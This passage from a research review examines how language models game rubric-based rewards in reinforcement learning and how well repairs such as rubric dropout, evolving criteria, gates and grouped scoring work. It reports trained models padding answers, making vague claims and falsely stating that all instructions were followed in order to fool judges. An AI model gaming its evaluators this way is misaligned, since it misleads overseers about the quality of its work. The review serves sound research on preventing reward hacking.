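The precautions didn't remove every problem. During training, the judge's ratings of the plans' efficiency in cost and effort rose, while Claude's fell. The experts' answers on feasibility support Claude's ratings. The experts valued the rigor that the trained model had learned to add, but not the complexity it had also learned to add.

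### Where a rubric is less gameable

There is fairly good evidence that rubrics can be gamed in different ways from overall scores. Models trained with rubrics learn to mention every topic, make vague claims that a lenient judge accepts, and say that they have met the criteria. Both rubrics and learned reward models encourage padding, but for different reasons. A reward model may simply score long answers higher, whereas a rubric also gives a long answer more chances to earn points.

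The evidence that rubrics are harder to game is strongest where a rubric checks something that the other reward ignores, such as mathematical reasoning. Models trained with checklists also did better than models trained with the same judge's overall scores, and Pombal and colleagues found less self-preference when judges checked criteria than when they compared whole answers. But none of these studies compared long training runs against a rubric and against an overall score to see which failed first. Compared with learned reward models, only carefully refined rubrics had a clear advantage.

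A developer can also use a rubric to trace undeserved points to a particular criterion, but not to detect when a response lacks a quality that the rubric leaves out.

| Reward | Usual exploit | How visible it is | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned preference score | Long, agreeable or persuasive answers | Length is easy to measure, but the score comes without reasons | Strong for length and sycophancy, from many studies since 2022 |
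| Judge's overall score | Whatever impresses the judge | Low, because one number covers everything | Worse training results than a checklist with the same judge, but no long-run comparison |
| Rubric | Vague coverage, padding and false claims of compliance | Good for undeserved points, poor for missing criteria | Direct measurements by Mahmoud and colleagues, and false claims in *OPD Before RL* |
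| Final-answer check | Recalled or lucky answers with unsound reasoning | Low unless someone reads the solution | Human-checked examples from Mang and colleagues, in mathematics only |

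## Which changes make rubrics harder to game?

The best-supported changes are to hide a random part of the rubric at each training step and to score related criteria together instead of adding up points for each one. Both reduce the loss of quality but don't eliminate it. The evidence is weaker for rubrics that change during training, criteria against known tricks, and gates that cancel points. Mahmoud and colleagues showed that using a stronger judge during training and stopping training earlier also help.

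### Hiding part of the rubric

A fixed rubric rewards the same shortcuts at every training step. Many machine-written rubrics repeat generic criteria such as "well-organized", so a model that opens every answer with a bulleted summary can gain points on thousands of questions. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, tried to make such shortcuts unreliable. At each step, they randomly dropped some of each rubric's criteria, usually 30% or 50%, from the reward. They scored all 16 answers to a question on the same remaining criteria so that GRPO could still compare them.

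The researchers trained Qwen3 models of three sizes on medical and science questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 training steps, GPT-4o-mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded each model's answers to questions from HealthBench's hard set and ResearchQA. The researchers tracked the gap between the two judges' scores and the share of criteria that were "overclaimed", meaning the training judge marked them as met but the stronger judge did not. If the training judge passes eight of ten equally weighted criteria, and the stronger judge passes five of those eight and one other, the gap is 20 points but 30% of the criteria are overclaimed.

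A growing gap is the warning sign, because a steady gap may only mean that one judge is more lenient. Without dropout, the largest model's gap on medical questions grew from 29 to 44 points. The stronger judge's score peaked around step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score kept rising. The table shows the results for the largest model, with the last three columns averaged over steps 400 to 600.

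| Subject and dropout | Stronger judge's highest score | Stronger judge's late score | Gap | Overclaimed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, none | 31.2 | 28.2 | 40.3 | 40.4% |
| Medicine, 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 38.4 | 37.2% |
| Science, none | 67.5 | 50.4 | 37.2 | 37.3% |
| Science, 50% | 69.8 | 57.4 | 29.5 | 29.5% |

The highest scores are similar with and without dropout, so its main effect is to slow the decline after the peak. A developer who trained without dropout and stopped at the peak would have a better model than one who used dropout and kept training past it. Dropout is therefore most useful when developers can't tell where the peak is.

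Across the three model sizes, two subjects and two dropout rates, the late score was higher with dropout than without it in 11 of 12 comparisons and tied in the other. But the researchers ran most settings only once. They trained the middle-sized model on medical questions twice with 50% dropout, and its late scores were 26.2 and 23.1, compared with 23.2 without dropout. The medical gains of one to three points could therefore be partly chance. The gains of six to seven points for the largest model in science are more convincing.

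Rubrics often state a requirement more than once, which weakens dropout. If three criteria repeat the same requirement and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, all three disappear only one time in eight. Yang and colleagues therefore grouped criteria with similar wording and kept or dropped each group as a block. This raised the late score by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points. The 2.8-point gain is doubtful because it compares a block run with the weaker of the two ordinary runs, and the stronger one beat both block runs.

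Dropout also can't help against a trick that raises scores on every criterion, such as a confident tone, because the trick still works with any half of the rubric.

### Rubrics that change with the model

Dropout doesn't fill the gaps in a rubric. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method meant to fill them during training. In one example, the rubric for a question about how to test for carbon dioxide gives points for mentioning that limewater turns milky. An answer that also includes an irrelevant fact about solubility still gets full marks. The method uses o3-mini to compare answers from the current model with answers from an earlier version and turn important differences into new weighted criteria.

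They show that if the true reward consists of the rubric plus some missing criteria, the error in each training update is at most proportional to the total weight of the missing criteria. Adding a missing criterion therefore lowers the limit on the error. But the proof applies only if the added criteria belong to the true reward, and o3-mini may add some that don't.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B separately on general questions and on expert questions. The first three columns below show the general models' win rates, and the last shows the expert models' accuracy on GPQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions.

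| Training reward | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 30.0 | 28.2 | 50.0 | 34.7 |
| Human rubrics | 46.4 | 28.0 | 52.4 | 36.2 |
| Human rubrics and fixed general criteria | 44.4 | 30.3 | 53.8 | 36.6 |
| Human rubrics and online criteria | 55.0 | 30.4 | 56.5 | 38.1 |

On AlpacaEval, adjusting for length removes the gain from human rubrics and shrinks the extra gain from online criteria from 8.6 points to 2.4. After that adjustment, the fixed criteria that Rezaei and colleagues took from Viswanathan and colleagues' checklist experiments do almost as well as online criteria, at much lower cost. Online criteria kept a small lead on GPQA, where a judge's preferences can't affect the result. Online criteria probably improve answers somewhat, but the study did not measure whether they reduce gaming.

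*DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to search the web and write reports with citations, using rubrics that changed during training. GPT-4.1 first wrote criteria from search results, so that they could include facts it didn't learn in its own training. At every training step, it used the model's latest answers to add criteria that rewarded useful new findings or penalized bad habits, such as copying sources word for word to raise the citation score. Training without the added criteria lowered the average benchmark score by up to 2 points, and the difference grew as training went on.

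To keep the rubric short, the system removes added criteria on which all the current answers score the same. This could let old exploits return. For example, once the model stops copying, every answer passes the criterion against copying, so the system can delete it. If the copying came back, GPT-4.1 would have to detect it again.

### Criteria against known tricks

A simpler approach is to wait for a trick to appear and write a criterion against it. *AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained Meta's Llama 4 Maverick to follow complicated instructions. Early in the experiments, the model began adding statements such as "all instructions are followed" to its answers, which misled the judge. The researchers added two criteria to every rubric, one against odd additions such as long self-evaluations and one against answers that end mid-sentence. They report that this fully solved the problem,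 but they support the claim with examples and don't count how often the tricks occurred before and after.

Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, examined answers with suspiciously high rewards, sorted the tricks into types, and wrote a separate rubric against them, which they used in all later stages of training. Failing a critical check like this one can cancel the points from everything else. They report that training became more stable and could continue longer, but they give no figures for training without this rubric.

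Neither study reports a systematic search for new tricks after the old ones disappeared. Self-praise is easy to ban because normal answers don't need it. The false credits that Mahmoud and colleagues found are harder to prevent because they went to vague or partial answers that looked ordinary.

### Absence criteria and gates

Mahmoud and colleagues suggested changing the balance of the rubric and adding criteria against specific errors as next steps. Nobody appears to have published an experiment yet that changes only the share of absence criteria.

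*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* comes closest to answering this question. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical questions and varied how the reward combined the criteria. They measured coverage with HealthBench's question-specific criteria, and appropriateness with a separate set of physicians' criteria, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly instead of burying it. The table gives averages over three runs.

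| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Points added up | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Points added up, different weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Points added up, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria in groups, all or nothing per group | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One overall score for the same list | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups with failure clauses | 36.8 | 35.0 |
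| Rewritten groups without failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 |

Appropriateness fell by 28.1 points when the rubric points were added up. Changing the weights or shortening the answers did not help, but scoring the criteria together recovered 30% to 38% of the loss.

Each group is a gate, since failing one criterion loses all the group's points. A failure clause also takes away those points for harm that no criterion mentions, such as delaying urgent care. Removing these clauses lowered appropriateness by 2.3 points, which is within the variation between runs. Giving partial credit for each group worked about as well as all or nothing (36.3), as did a single overall score. So the experiment supports scoring criteria together, but it doesn't show that strict gates are necessary.

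All the models trained with these rewards still scored much lower on appropriateness than the untrained model. Training the model to imitate example answers from the same dataset did better, with an appropriateness score of 66.3 and about the same coverage as the best reward, but that model did worse on multiple-choice medical exam questions. For some tasks, the best way to prevent a rubric from being gamed may be not to use it as a reward.

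The evidence for gates is better when the correct answer is known. *LongTraceRL* (2026) trained a model to answer questions about long documents and gave it rubric points only if its final answer was correct. Removing this gate lowered the average benchmark score from 59.0 to 57.1. The total reward ended up higher without the gate because wrong answers also received rubric points, even though the model gave fewer correct answers and met fewer criteria.

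He et al. tested the strictest gate, which gives a reward only if an answer meets every criterion. Their model scored 58.1 on their benchmark with this reward, compared with 53.6 when the reward was the share of criteria met. But the benchmark also counts only answers that meet every criterion, so it favors the strict reward. Even so, the share-based reward scored higher on instructions carried over from earlier in a conversation, 64.4 to 56.4.

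None of these experiments tested a gate that caps the score of an open-ended answer when it contains a factual error.

### Testing a rubric before training

Some weaknesses are visible before any training. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and measured how the reward changed.

| Edit | Points added up | Rewritten groups with failure clauses |
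|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without analyzing it | +7.3 | +2.2 |
| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −2.2 |

If a rubric adds up points, a model could omit the key advice, name one more item and get a higher score. A developer can test any rubric for this at much less than the cost of training a model.

*ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) tests whether a machine-written rubric gives more points to a dishonest answer than to one that admits the available evidence can't answer the question. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faulty rubrics before training starts, and describes this as complementary to methods used during training, such as dropout.

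### Who checked the results

None of the studies of repairs had people compare answers from models trained with and without the repair.

| Repair | Extra cost | How researchers checked it |
|---|---|---|
| Dropout | No extra judge calls | A judge from another model family, using the benchmarks' rubrics |
| Online criteria | Extra answers and comparisons at every step | A judge from another family, plus tests with official answers |
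| Evolving rubrics in *DR Tulu* | New criteria at every step | Benchmark rubrics that people wrote or verified |
| Criteria against known tricks | Someone has to find the tricks | Examples or general observations |
| Grouped criteria | One rewriting pass before training | Judges from two other families, with and without a rubric |

A judge from another model family can still miss what the rubrics leave out if it also uses a rubric. The study of grouped criteria avoided this by also having its judges compare answers without one. In those comparisons, the judges disagreed about whether the trained model was better than the untrained one.

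*MetaRubric* (2026) includes multiple-choice questions that a reader should be able to answer from a response only if the response states the relevant facts. These questions could catch responses that mention a topic without making the required claim. Researchers could also test changes to rubrics in the environment that Wang and colleagues built, where they would know which bias the model is exploiting.

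### Repairs that work against each other

Scoring each criterion in a separate call reduces the halo effect, but in experiments by Pombal and colleagues it either did not change self-preference or slightly increased it. A developer who uses separate calls should therefore choose a judge from a different model family than the model being trained.

Dropout can weaken a gate, because if a rubric has only one criterion against false claims, 50% dropout switches it off about half the time. Yang and colleagues suggest exempting criteria that should always apply, but a model can then learn to exploit the judge's mistakes on those criteria, since they count at every step. Strict gates also give a model less to learn from. When *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* merged all the groups into one, every answer got the same reward in about two-thirds of the sets compared.

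The system in *DR Tulu* keeps the added criteria on which the current answers differ most. Yang and colleagues tested a related method that gives such criteria more weight. Late in training, the stronger judge gave the resulting model a score of 27.0, compared with 28.2 for ordinary training. They suspect the method concentrates training on the criteria the model is learning to game. *DR Tulu* also continually replaces its criteria, which may limit this problem.

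Changing the rubric during training also makes scores hard to compare over time. A 70 at step 500 may reflect better answers than a 70 at step 100, or only easier criteria. Shao and colleagues found that a higher training reward did not necessarily mean better benchmark results. *AMARIS* (2026) keeps a fixed set of "anchor" criteria alongside the changing ones, and its instructions include a warning that drastic changes can destabilize a model that is learning well. But if the fixed criteria also count toward the reward, the model can learn to game them. Rezaei and colleagues instead measured progress on separate questions, with human-written rubrics that never changed and were not used in training.
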